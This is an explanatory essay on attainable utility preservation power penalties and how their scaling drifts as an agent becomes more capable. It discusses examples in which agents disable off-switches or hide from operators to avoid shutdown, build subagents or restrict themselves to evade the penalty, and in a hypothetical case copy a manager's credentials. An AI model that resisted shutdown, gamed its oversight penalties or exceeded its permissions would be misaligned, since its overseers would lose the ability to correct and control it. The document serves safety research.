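# Recalibrating power penalties as the penalized AI agent becomes more capable

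## What a power penalty measures

A power penalty reduces an AI agent's reward when its actions change how much it could achieve. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns which actions to take from a numerical score called the reward. The best-known power penalty is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed in *Conservative Agency* to protect against badly written rewards.

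"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" describes reward design as a game in rounds. The designers write a reward, the agent pursues it, and the designers correct any mistake they notice before the next round. A correction comes too late if the agent has already wrecked a machine that the corrected task needs. Nobody can list beforehand everything an agent should leave alone, so attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes the agent for changes in its ability to pursue other goals, more or less whatever those goals are. The hope is that this also preserves its ability to pursue the right one.

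### Reward, value and doing nothing

A household robot has orders to put a bag of rubbish in the bin outside. Its reward function, the rule that turns events into a score, gives 1 when the bag lands in the bin and 0 at every other moment. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the bin is two steps away, the value of the robot's situation, meaning the highest discounted total it can expect from there, is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

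An action's Q-value is the value of taking that action and then acting as well as possible. If the robot stands still for one step and then does the job as well as it can, the reward comes a step later, so the Q-value of standing still is 0.729. Standing still is called the no-op, written ∅. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the no-op the same effect as turning the agent off for that step.

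### Attainable utility as a measure of power

Apart from dealing with the rubbish, the same robot could be asked to tidy the living room, sweep the front step or water the garden. Each of these jobs has its own reward function. The robot's attainable utility for a job is the highest expected reward it could collect for that job from its current state, whether or not it ever does the job.

Attainable utility comes close to what people ordinarily mean by power when it is measured across many goals rather than one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes the 2021 definition by Turner and other co-authors, in which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their final version excludes the reward for the agent's current state, because power should reflect only the agent's ability to affect what happens next. Shutdown is the extreme case of losing power, since it removes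 nearly every option at once.

It is less obvious why a handful of arbitrary goals should stand in for the one the designers care about. Turner's informal answer, in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021), was that abilities tend to rise and fall together. Given two tasks, a dead agent can do neither, and a faster one can probably do both better. He added that he had no formal account of this in 2019 and wrote the 2021 paper partly to find one. The early evidence is decent, but it comes from gridworlds, which are puzzles on a small board of squares. Turner and colleagues created each arbitrary goal by giving every possible state of the board a random reward between 0 and 1, and found that five such goals were enough to produce careful behaviour. They argue that if abilities were unrelated, it would have taken an enormous number of random goals to hit on one resembling "don't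 have side effects".

Filan also asked whose power the penalty measures. When a robot breaks a vase, the owner's loss is what matters, yet AUP measures what the robot can do. Turner granted that convenience is a big part of the reason, because designers know the robot's possible actions and nobody knows how to write down a human's. As a partial defence, he argued that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how far the owner's prospects can have fallen. This assumes that the robot's abilities correspond to what its owner values, which he said isn't always true.

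### The objective, term by term

AUP replaces the task reward with a new one:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) \;=\; R(s,a)\;-\;\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\right|}{\text{unit}(s)}$$

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and R(s,a) is the ordinary task reward. Turner and colleagues call the other goals auxiliary. For each auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s,a) is the agent's attainable utility if it takes action a now, and Q_i(s,∅) is its attainable utility if it does nothing for one step. The formula adds up the absolute differences between these two values across the auxiliary goals.

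The sum then needs a unit, because multiplying every auxiliary reward by a hundred would make it a hundred times larger without changing the best way to pursue those goals. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by a reference quantity, by default the total attainable utility of doing nothing. The strictness parameter, λ, sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of change. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as how strongly the designers suspect that the task reward is wrong.

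Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot stands at the open front door with the rubbish. If it does nothing, its attainable utilities for the living room, the front step and the garden are 8, 6 and 6, which makes the unit 20. If it walks out and lets the door lock behind it, they become 0, 6 and 6. The change is 8, or 0.4 of a unit, so at a strictness of 0.5 the penalty is 0.2. The robot could instead spend a step propping the door open, which we assume changes none of the three utilities. Without the penalty, letting the door lock scores 0.81 and propping it open scores 0.729. With the penalty, letting the door lock scores only 0.61, so the robot props it open.

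The discount factor γ also affects the penalty. At low γ, the auxiliary values depend heavily on what is nearby, so in the gridworlds the agent got a large penalty just for moving around. In the puzzle where the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, Turner and colleagues got their best results with γ near 0.996.

### What the agent compares its action with

The formula above compares acting with one step of not acting, which is one of three baselines in the literature. A baseline is the situation to which we compare the result of an action.

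- The starting-state baseline is the situation in which the agent began. Anything that has changed since then counts, including changes the agent had no part in, such as the movement of a clock's hands.
- The inaction baseline is the situation that would exist now if the agent had never acted at all. Natural change drops out, but the agent goes on paying for its own results for as long as they last.
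- The stepwise inaction baseline is the situation that would follow if the agent had acted just as it did until now and then did nothing for this one step. The agent pays for each action once, and the no-op is always free.

Each baseline rests on an assumption about what keeps the world suitable for the correct goal. The starting-state baseline assumes that the initial arrangement does, and the inaction baseline assumes that the natural course of events does. The stepwise inaction baseline assumes that a world that keeps responding to the agent, including through people's responses, does. Small tests exposed perverse incentives in the first two baselines, and AUP uses the third.

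A single step can be too short a comparison, though. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and whose only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Doing nothing at the first step barely reduces its ability to do so, because it can still disable the switch at the second. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at a γ of 0.996. Turner and colleagues propose looking further ahead, by comparing the end point of taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps with the end point of doing nothing throughout. Krakovna and colleagues object that this still misses whatever happens after the chosen end point, and they give a formula that adds up the discounted differences over all later steps.

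Some environments have no real no-op. In his interview with Filan, Turner gives the example of a world shaped like a branching tree, where the agent must keep moving and every move closes off some branches. He thought a good no-op keeps the important options open, but that this was only part of the answer.

### Why gains cost as much as losses

Penalizing an agent for becoming more able seems odd at first, since nobody minds if a robot gets better at the right task. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues favour, penalizes an action for making states harder to reach and ignores the states that it makes easier to reach.

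The case for penalizing both gains and losses in attainable utility is about shutdown. Suppose a factory robot predicts that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. Its attainable utility under the no-op is then close to zero for every goal, because a robot that is off collects no reward. Hiding from the operators would keep it running and so raise its attainable utility for every goal. A penalty on losses alone would ignore this, while a penalty on absolute change would be large. Designers have reason to penalize losses because the robot must stay able to pursue the right goal, and reason to penalize gains like this one because they must stay able to give it that goal.

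Turner and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where the agent could reach its target only by first disabling an off-switch. The agent disabled the switch under relative reachability and under a variant of AUP that penalized only losses. Under full AUP, planning nine steps ahead, it left the switch alone and was shut down. At ordinary strictness, an agent using a simpler version of AUP, which learned its values from experience and did not look ahead, also disabled the switch because of the delay problem described above. Penalizing gains was necessary in that test, but it did not work unless the comparison covered enough time.

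The drawback is that the penalty also applies to harmless gains in power. Suppose the robot at the front door picks up the owner's spare keys, and its three attainable utilities rise from 8, 6 and 6 to 9, 8 and 9. The total change is 6, so the penalty is 0.3 of a unit, whether the robot means to steal the car or to avoid locking itself out.

### Whose numbers these are

The agent computes every part of the fraction itself, with no outside measurement. In the 2019 experiments, it learned the Q-values for 30 random auxiliary goals over 6,000 practice runs, exploring at random for the first 4,000, and calculated its penalty from those values. The planning versions, which had a perfect model of the board, used the same learned values. Turner and colleagues proved that, with finitely many states and actions and enough exploration, the penalty and the combined reward converge to fixed values. Before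 then, the penalty for the same action in the same state can change during training. The proof covers one fixed set of states and actions, so when an agent acquires a new kind of action, its penalty and combined reward begin converging to different limits.

The size of the penalty therefore depends on how capable the agent is. The evaluator is whatever produces the estimates at a given time. If the robot's evaluator doesn't account for the spare keys opening anything, picking them up changes none of its estimates and incurs no penalty. Once the evaluator has learned about the locks, picking up the same keys in the same house incurs a penalty of 0.3 of a unit. Skill can also reduce the penalty. A robot that has learned to pick locks loses little when the front door slams, so the penalty for the same action falls from 0.4 of a unit to nearly zero, even though the owner is just as locked out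 as before. The unit also changes, because it comes from the same evaluator.

### Limits of the framework

All of this describes an agent that works out what its objective rewards and then does it. The planning agents on the gridworlds were built to work this way. A large neural network trained by reinforcement learning may not, and Turner has become a well-known critic of assuming that it does. His essay *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* restates his 2022 position that reward in training reinforces whatever computations led to it, and that the resulting network need not aim at reward for its own sake. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude in stages toward rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. He concedes that this tests only one way of pursuing reward. He also now thinks direct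 pursuit of reward is more likely than he did in 2022, in part because language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins.

A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that Turner limited the claim to model-free methods, which adjust behaviour without predicting its results, and argues that any highly capable agent will predict and plan. On that view, the planning picture fits agents better as they improve. I see no way to settle this from gridworlds, but it matters a lot for a power penalty. A planner takes the penalty, weighted by λ, into account in every decision. For a network trained on the penalized reward, the penalty discourages the power-gaining actions that occurred in training and that the evaluator noticed, and what the network does elsewhere is an open question.

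In 2021 Turner also told Filan that even with a perfect way to limit an agent's impact, competing firms would be tempted to raise the limit a little further each time. He added that the approach did not address inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system has taken on the goal its designers trained it for.

### Use in practice

No developer appears to have reported training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) with a power penalty in a research paper since 2025, though system cards, the safety documents that developers publish alongside their models, might report it. AUP's shortcomings may be enough to explain why the papers don't. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists three: AUP requires computing an optimal Q-function for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and doesn't guarantee any limit on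 how often harm occurs. The paper's method keeps the form of the AUP penalty but applies it after training, to choose among the actions that a language model proposes.

Two other recent proposals are related but don't use the penalty on a deployed model. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) is a theoretical design for agents that accept correction, and one of its five objectives is a version of AUP based on the agent's beliefs. *RLVP* (2026) trains language agents with a penalty for breaking rules that a program can check, which is unrelated to power. Agents trained on that penalty alone, with no task reward, ended with a success rate of zero in every run. This result matters for AUP because its formula combines a task reward with a penalty.

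## Four units for sizing the penalty

In the front-door example, the unit was 20, the sum of what the robot could achieve at its three other jobs after doing nothing for one step. Turner and his co-authors have tried other ways of setting the unit, and one of their papers leaves it out. λ sets the penalty per unit, so a larger unit lowers the penalty for every action.

### Leaving the unit out

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, took AUP from small gridworlds to SafeLife, a set of large puzzle levels based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. They credit their formula to the earlier gridworld work, but the divisor that depended on the agent's situation is gone:

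$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\right|$$

The number of auxiliary goals is n. Dividing by n turns the sum into an average, so a longer list of goals doesn't raise the penalty by itself. Dividing by n also avoids the usual problems with denominators, because n can't shrink to zero and the agent can't increase it to lower its penalty.

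The drawback is that designers have to adjust λ for the scale of the auxiliary rewards. When the robot let the door lock behind it, its attainable utilities changed by 8 in total, an average of 2.67 over three jobs. With λ at 0.5, the penalty would be 1.33, more than the robot earns for taking out the rubbish. To restore the original example's penalty of 0.2, the designers would have to set λ to 0.075. If they then multiplied the scores for all three jobs by ten, they would have to cut λ to 0.0075 to keep the robot's behavior the same.

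In SafeLife, the auxiliary reward was the output of a small neural network that learned, from 100,000 steps of random play, to compress the view of the board into one number, so nobody chose the reward's scale. The team spent another million steps training a Q-value network for that reward, then froze it while the agent trained under the penalty, which kept the scale fixed for the rest of the run. A new network could easily have produced a different range of numbers, and the same λ would then have given a penalty of a different strength.

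### Total no-op ability

The 2019 default, which gave the 20 in the front-door example, is

$$\text{unit}(s)=\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

This unit measures a change as a fraction of the total the agent could have achieved if it had done nothing for one step. Turner and colleagues allow it only when the auxiliary rewards are positive. With negative rewards, the total could be zero, making the penalty infinite, or negative, turning the penalty into a bonus.

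This unit has an odd effect on finishing the job. In most of the 2019 gridworlds the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square, and reaching it ends the level. After that the agent can collect nothing for any auxiliary goal, so every Q_i(s,a) is zero, and the top of the fraction becomes

$$\sum_i \left|\,0-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\right| = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing),$$

which is the unit itself. The ratio is exactly 1 whichever auxiliary goals the experimenters drew, so the reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ. With λ above 1 this is negative. Waiting for the level to time out scores zero, so the agent never finishes.

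Turner and colleagues point out that the limit of 1 holds across different boards and random goals, which is good evidence that the unit works as intended. But finishing a harmless task is also penalized as much as the largest possible loss, one whole unit, because ending the level takes every attainable utility to zero, and none can fall lower.

Gains have no such ceiling. If doing nothing leads straight to shutdown, the unit is close to zero, and any action that keeps the agent running gets a penalty of many units. Suppose the factory robot's total is 0.2 if it waits for the operators and 20 if it hides. The penalty for hiding is then 99 units. Designers would welcome a large penalty there, though its size comes mostly from dividing by a very small number. The opposite problem also occurs, because the unit grows with the agent's general ability and so makes the penalty for any fixed change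 smaller.

### A reference action

Turner and colleagues also let designers divide by the penalty of "some mild action". If a_ref is that reference action, the unit is

$$\text{unit}(s)=\sum_i \left|\,Q_i(s,a_{\text{ref}})-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\right|$$

The idea is older than the 2019 paper. In Turner's first version of the penalty, from 2018, the auxiliary goals were all the scoring rules that a computer program could calculate from the agent's history, with scores between 0 and 1 and more weight on shorter programs. No real agent could work through that list. The method for setting the unit, which he called ImpactUnit, doesn't depend on it, and goes like this:

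1. The designers build a device that spends a tiny amount of energy making one paperclip whenever the agent sends it a signal. Sending the signal is the reference action.
2. At every time step the agent estimates how much sending the signal now would change its attainable utilities. It needn't actually send it. Only the immediate effect counts, because the aim is to isolate the resources that one paperclip uses up.
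3. In case the signal happens to have unusually large consequences at that moment, the agent makes the same estimate for 50 similar actions and keeps the smallest that isn't zero.
4. It compares this number with the ones from all earlier steps, and the smallest non-zero value so far becomes the unit.
5. Any action that the agent expects to raise the unit costs an extra 1.01.
6. If the current estimate is zero, every action except the no-op costs 1.01. The agent stops, and the designers can have it signal that it has stopped so that they can take it offline.

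The figure of 1.01 works because the task score in this version lies between 0 and 1. A penalty above 1 is larger than any score an action could get, and the no-op is never penalized.

For each action in its plan, the agent then subtracts the penalty divided by N × ImpactUnit. N is a whole number that Turner called the impact budget, and 1/N serves as λ. He proved that the agent never takes an action whose penalty exceeds N units. The budget covers a long period (he suggested a hundred years), and past penalties count against the agent until the period ends.

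One of his examples shows how the size of the unit can change what the agent does. An agent earns 1 for spilling a bucket of red paint onto the next square, and it can also walk through a one-way door into a closet. There are four equally weighted goals: the square painted, the square unpainted, the agent in the closet and the agent outside it. Spilling the paint rules out one of the four, a penalty of 0.25. Entering the closet rules out two, a penalty of 0.5. With N at 1 and the unit at 0.5, spilling the paint scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, entering the closet scores −1, and doing nothing scores 0, so the agent spills the paint. If the unit were 0.2, the scaled penalty for spilling the paint would be 1.25, more than the reward of 1, so the agent would do nothing.

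All of the minimums deliberately push the unit down. Turner wanted a number no larger than the impact of one paperclip, and a unit that is too small makes the agent too cautious instead of too bold. But a running minimum can never rise again. If a single bad estimate is a hundred times too low, every later penalty will be a hundred times too large, and the agent will probably do nothing from then on. Turner's argument that the smallest value so far tracks current circumstances therefore holds only when circumstances call for a smaller unit.

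The running minimum also affects the agent's timing. Turner proved that the agent rates a plan the same way before and during its execution if the unit stays constant. He argued informally that the same holds for a unit the agent re-estimates, because an agent never expects its own estimates to move in a particular direction. That is true of the estimates, but their minimum can only stay the same or fall. An agent that understands this expects later actions to be penalized at least as heavily as current ones, so it has a slight reason to act early. The extra penalty for raising the unit also becomes mostly unnecessary, because no action can raise a minimum over past values.

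A unit based on making one paperclip is sensitive to noise, because the action's effect is a tiny difference between two learned values. In the 2019 gridworlds, such values could be as large as 250, so an error of a tenth of a percent would be 0.25, which could easily exceed the paperclip's effect. Taking the smallest of 50 estimates of that effect tends to select one in which the errors happened to cancel. The 2019 experiments all divided by total no-op ability, so they provide no evidence on how steady a measured reference action would be.

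### What Proposition 1 covers

The penalty needs a unit because the scale of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary. Proposition 1 in the 2019 paper describes how changing that scale affects the penalty.

If the designers replace every auxiliary reward X with cX + b, where c is positive, the best way to pursue each goal stays the same. Each Q-value becomes cQ + b/(1 − γ), where b/(1 − γ) is the value of collecting an extra b at every step from now on. The penalty subtracts one Q-value from another, so this term cancels and the new penalty is c times the old one.

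With no unit, the penalty stays c times too large. A reference action is the safest unit because its measured effect is itself a penalty, so it also grows by a factor of c and the ratio stays the same. Dividing by total no-op ability corrects for c but not b. Suppose the robot at the front door gets one extra point per step for each of its three jobs, whatever it does. With γ at 0.9, this adds 10 to every value, and the no-op values go from 8, 6 and 6 to 18, 16 and 16. The change from letting the door lock is still 8, but the unit rises from 20 to 50, so the penalty falls from 0.4 to 0.16 even though nothing about the house or the robot has changed.

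The bonus b cancels only if it keeps arriving whatever the agent does. If reaching a goal ends the level and stops the payments, b doesn't cancel for that action, and even a reference action won't protect the ratio.

Proposition 1 also covers rescaling the task reward. If designers raise the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to 10, they have to multiply λ by 10 to get the same behaviour. The rule that λ above 1 stops the agent from finishing therefore assumes that this reward is 1.

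None of this protects the penalty from a change in the agent. Proposition 1 compares two ways of scoring the same agent in the same world, so c multiplies every value alike. Suppose the robot learns to climb in through a window. Its attainable utility for tidying the living room after the door locks rises from 0 to 7, while the values for the other jobs, and all three values for doing nothing, stay the same. Only one of the six values changes, which no choice of c and b applied to all three jobs could produce. A reference action is still unaffected by rescaling, but the penalty for the same locked door falls from 8 to 1 before the division.

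### The disadvantage of inaction

By 2020 Turner was thinking about agents far more capable than people, and he changed the auxiliary goals along with the unit. He started from a penalty with one auxiliary goal, survival, which gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is switched on, and divided the penalty by the survival value of doing nothing. He thought this was a pretty good measure of power, since gathering resources, avoiding deactivation and taking over the world would all raise it. He then made four changes, the third of which is the new unit.

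Turner first dropped the survival goal, because a clever agent could get around a penalty based on it. The agent could build a machine that watches its behaviour and steps in whenever it pursues survival for its own sake, which would keep its survival value at the original level. The agent could then become vastly more able to do its actual task without changing the measured quantity. Turner instead used the task reward itself as the auxiliary goal. He reasoned that an agent gains power in order to do better at its own goal, so a penalty on becoming better able to pursue that goal should remove the motive. He added that the penalized agent can never collect more than its attainable utility for the plain task, because the penalty only subtracts, so limiting that utility also limits what the agent can collect.

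This would also penalize the agent simply for earning reward, because a Q-value includes the reward that an action earns at once. Turner removed the immediate reward and compared only the value of the situations that follow. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if grabbing the task reward one step at a time is safe, since the penalty now ignores that reward.

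The unit came next. With total no-op ability the penalty shrinks as the agent becomes more powerful, because doing nothing for a step is worth more to a stronger agent. Turner also suspected that equal changes in value don't mean equal changes in power. On a scale where 1 is the most the agent could get, he thought it might climb from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 probably involves taking power away from people. The best possible plan of a superintelligent agent might lose hardly any value even if its designers locked it in a sealed computer. So he replaced the unit with the amount the agent gives up by waiting one step:

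$$\text{unit}(s)=V(s)-Q(s,\varnothing)$$

V(s) is the value of the current situation, and both terms now refer to the task itself. If the two terms are equal, doing nothing is already optimal, and Turner has the agent do nothing.

Finally he stopped penalizing losses. A cautious agent will often pass up chances to do better at its task, and he didn't want to punish it for that or for using up a one-off opportunity. The result is his equation 5:

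$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\max\!\big(\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}[V(s'')],\;0\,\big)}{V(s)-Q(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here s′ is the situation after the action, s″ is the situation after doing nothing, and 𝔼 is the expected value.

The fraction has a simple meaning when neither the action nor the no-op earns anything immediately. In that case Q(s,a) is just γ times the expected value of what follows, and the same goes for the no-op, so the fraction for any action that beats waiting is

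$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,\varnothing)}{V(s)-Q(s,\varnothing)}$$

Apart from the factor 1/γ, this measures where the action falls on a scale from 0, for doing nothing, to 1, for the best thing the agent could do. Turner noted that the penalty is generally no larger than λ. Here the exact maximum is λ/γ, which is close to λ when γ is close to 1.

This yardstick is sensible for an agent with an enormous range of options. If the best way to make paperclips is to seize the world's factories, running one machine as instructed gets the agent only a tiny part of the way there and incurs a very small penalty. But the yardstick comes from the best plan, which may be harmless. Suppose the household robot is two steps from the bin and γ is 0.9. Its value is 0.81. A step towards the bin raises that to 0.9, while waiting leaves it at 0.81, so the numerator is 0.09. The denominator is 0.81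 − 0.729 = 0.081. The ratio is 1.11, or 1/γ, and it is the same for the second step. Dropping the bag in the bin incurs no penalty, because nothing of value remains afterwards. With discounting, the robot's expected total is 0.81 − 2.11λ, so at any strictness λ above about 0.38 it leaves the rubbish where it is.

Equation 5 therefore discourages patient work. Each step towards a larger, later reward can be penalized by up to λ/γ, while taking a small reward now without changing the situation incurs no penalty. A reader of Turner's proposal raised essentially this worry, that the agent might repeat a mildly rewarding action forever instead of working towards something much better. Turner agreed that the criticism had some force.

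Another reader noticed that the agent has some influence over the unit. The unit is large whenever the agent would lose a lot by waiting, and a large unit shrinks the penalty for moderately ambitious actions. So an agent could create one moment of great urgency and seize power then, perhaps giving up its chance of reaching distant galaxies to get control of the Milky Way. Turner replied that designers can cap the reward at 1, and that a reasonable plan probably earns at least a fifth of the maximum, which limits how much the agent could gain by doing this. He admitted he didn't know what would happen if the reward for reasonable plans was very low.

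### The shutdown gridworld

Turner tested equation 5 on the off-switch board from the 2019 experiments, where the switch blocks the way to the goal. The agent that didn't plan ahead disabled the switch at every λ up to 1 under the older formula, but only at λ up to 0.125 under equation 5.

The improvement is hard to interpret because the two formulas use different units, so λ means something different in each. In the old formula, almost the whole penalty came from finishing the level, which is why the limit was 1. In equation 5, finishing carries no penalty, and the penalty comes from the steps leading up to it. If each of those steps adds about λ to the penalty, a route of seven or eight steps gives a limit close to one eighth, so the length of the route may be enough to explain the result.

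The same arithmetic applies to the step that disables the switch. The ratio for the best available action is 1/γ regardless of what waiting would lead to, so disabling the switch is penalized no more than an ordinary step towards the goal. On this board, an agent that stays put behaves the same as one that respects its off-switch. Without the switch, the same λ would probably stop the agent from reaching a harmless goal by an equally long route.

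Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, objected that this was the only test of the new formula and was far from enough. She wanted an environment where the agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. She suspected that as λ rose, the agent would go straight from taking over the world to doing nothing. Turner accepted that nobody had tested the formula thoroughly and thought such experiments would make a good project for a newcomer to the field.

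### Agents that restrict themselves

Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* presents an attack on the numerator that no choice of unit can fix. Its gridworld contains an agent, the parts of a second robot, and two buttons. The task gives a reward of 1 the first time a robot steps on the blue button. The auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on the red button, and the penalty depends on how quickly the agent could make that happen.

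The agent builds the second robot without legs, programs it to stand still for two turns and then do whatever the agent would like done, and attaches the legs last. At every stage, the agent's fastest way to get the red button pressed is still to walk over and press it, and the two idle turns keep the robot from helping or interfering. The attainable utility therefore doesn't change, and the agent incurs no penalty. From then on the agent does nothing, so under the stepwise baseline the penalty stays at zero while the second robot acts without restriction.

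Letting several steps of inaction pass before measuring helps a little, because the agent then does nothing in both the imagined case and the real one, and the robot can't tell them apart. But when Armstrong compared the agent with a history of never acting, he found that a penalty on gains still fails. The agent can stay at home and send the robot down a short corridor that the agent couldn't use itself without a penalty. The penalty on losses worked much better, which Armstrong said surprised him. An agent that gives away its only legs can no longer reach the red button, and it is penalized for that unless it can still order the robot there. Equation 5 keeps the penalty on gains and drops the one on losses. Armstrong's result is some evidence against Turner's last change, though it doesn't transfer directly because it concerns a separate auxiliary goal and another baseline.

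The agent can also carry out this attack without a second robot. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by closing off some of its own options. In Armstrong's example, an agent makes itself unable to turn while walking. It can then walk straight past the red button without any rise in its measured ability to press it. Elsewhere he compares this to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast so that he could safely listen to the sirens. Designers can't fix the problem by adding the second robot's abilities to the sum, because the agent could use a rolling boulder instead, and it makes no sense to ask what a boulder could do if it chose to.

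Turner hoped that using the agent's own reward would rule out such tricks. He argued that a subagent would remove the penalty by destroying the agent's ability to do better at its task, so the agent would have little reason to build one. Armstrong answered that the values in the formula are the agent's, so the subagent only has to leave the agent helpless, with all its actions equally good, while the subagent pursues the task itself.

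He also had a way to hide the construction, based on a problem another forum user had spotted. Say the subagent takes ten turns to build. If the agent finishes on time, the subagent holds the agent still for one turn, then pursues the task. If the agent pauses for a turn and finishes late, the subagent starts on the task immediately. Either way they lose one turn, so continuing to build has the same value as pausing, and the penalty for continuing is zero.

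The safeguards in the units don't help here either. Once all of the agent's actions are equally good, V(s) equals Q(s,∅), so the unit in equation 5 is zero and Turner's rule requires the agent to do nothing. ImpactUnit also falls to zero if sending the paperclip signal has no effect on a helpless agent, and the same rule applies. But an agent that has handed its work to a subagent can follow this rule while the subagent continues the work.

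Turner mostly accepted the point and wondered whether some design would leave the agent with no reason to restrict itself. He remained fairly hopeful, and cited Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of the next success from the record so far. People had often told him that a new problem doomed the approach, and each problem had turned out to be fixable. Armstrong replied that people had often told him an impact penalty would work, and he had always found a way to break it.

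### Whether the agent's own reward tracks power

Krakovna's deeper objection was to using the agent's own reward as the goal. If that reward were a good approximation of what people want, nobody would need a penalty. A random set of auxiliary goals has a decent chance of covering the outcomes that people care about, whereas the agent's own reward may cover none of them. She illustrated this with an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape, causing a pandemic. The pandemic doesn't help the AI design viruses, so Equation 5 would penalize it for reading biology textbooks but not for causing the pandemic.

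Turner agreed that the formula was the wrong tool for SafeLife and for ordinary side effects. He was aiming at superintelligent agents, which he expected to avoid breaking vases for as long as people had power over them. He thought badly specified goals lead to catastrophe mainly because they reward seizing power, so an agent without that incentive would have no reason to cause one. Krakovna doubted this because pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change are dangerous even when nobody is trying to take over the world, and a capable AI could also trigger one without seeking power.

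Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, argued that auxiliary goals work as a proxy for power because the agent isn't pursuing them, so its ability to achieve them rises and falls as it pursues something else. By contrast, a perfect planner in a predictable world already knows how well it will achieve its own goal, and carrying out its plan doesn't change that expectation. The formula then has to compare the plan with an artificially worse one, such as waiting for a step.

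He showed the consequence in a simplified case, in which the unit is constant and doing nothing leaves the world exactly as it was. Each step's penalty is then proportional to the rise in V. Along a path where V keeps rising, the discounted sum of these penalties equals a fixed amount plus a penalty on every state in proportion to V, so the agent is in effect penalized for being in good situations. Shah thought this had more in common with satisficing (settling for a good enough result) or quantilization (choosing at random from the better options) than with any measure of power. He preferred both because they are simpler.

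Turner still thought there was a natural idea underneath. He imagined telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips this month, but warning that the manager would be fired for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. Shah answered that this works only because the instruction lists what is forbidden. He asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, buy a second factory, make the staff work longer hours, persuade people to hand over their paperclips, or switch to a better source of steel. Turner said these were good questions and that he wanted to think about them more.

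## How each unit drifts as the agent improves

A well-chosen unit can cancel a rescaling of the auxiliary rewards, but agents rarely improve that evenly. When they don't, the size and direction of the change in the penalty for an unchanged action depend on the unit. This section follows one invented example through each unit.

### An office agent at the start

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to process expense claims. Besides its routine work, the agent can do three things:

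- It can save an empty file in a shared folder. This is the reference action, and it changes the agent's total attainable utility by 0.1.
- It can tidy the archive of old claims, a legitimate task with a reward of 0.2. Everything is easier to find afterwards, so attainable utility changes by 0.5.
- It can copy a manager's login credentials and approve claims itself. The reward is 1, and attainable utility changes by 5.

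If the agent does nothing for one step, its total attainable utility is 10. The designers want it to tidy the archive and leave the credentials alone, so they aim for penalties of 0.15 and 1.5. Tidying then scores 0.05 and copying scores −0.5. With no unit, a λ of 0.3 achieves this, because 0.3 × 0.5 is 0.15 and 0.3 × 5 is 1.5. With total no-op ability λ has to be 3, and with the reference action it has to be 0.03. (A λ of 3 would keep an agent from finishing any of the 2019 gridworlds, but the office agent's work has no last step that ends everything.)

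All three formulas now produce the same behaviour, with the same margin for error. The agent gives up on the archive if the penalty for tidying rises by more than a third, and it copies the credentials if the penalty for copying falls by more than a third.

Designers can measure the reference action's effect once and freeze the result, measure it again at every step, or keep the lowest non-zero reading so far, as in Turner's 2018 design. The table gives the tidying penalty first, then the copying penalty. The agent tidies when the tidying penalty is below 0.2 and copies when the copying penalty is below 1.

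| Change in the agent | No unit | Total no-op ability | Frozen reference | Re-measured reference | Lowest reading so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 / 1.5 | 0.15 / 1.5 | 0.15 / 1.5 | 0.15 / 1.5 | 0.15 / 1.5 |
| Every value doubles | 0.3 / 3 | 0.15 / 1.5 | 0.3 / 3 | 0.15 / 1.5 | 0.3 / 3 |
| No-op ability alone rises to 40 | 0.15 / 1.5 | 0.0375 / 0.375 | 0.15 / 1.5 | 0.15 / 1.5 | 0.15 / 1.5 |
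| The reference action's effect alone rises to 0.5 | 0.15 / 1.5 | 0.15 / 1.5 | 0.15 / 1.5 | 0.03 / 0.3 | 0.15 / 1.5 |
| One false reading of 0.01 | 0.15 / 1.5 | 0.15 / 1.5 | 0.15 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 15 for one step | 1.5 / 15 from then on |

### When every value doubles

Suppose the company installs a version of the agent that is twice as good at everything. Its no-op ability is 20, the three actions change its attainable utility by 0.2, 1 and 10, and the rewards stay at 0.2 and 1. With no unit, the penalty for tidying the archive rises to 0.3, more than the 0.2 reward, so the agent stops doing it. Any uniform improvement of more than a third would have the same result.

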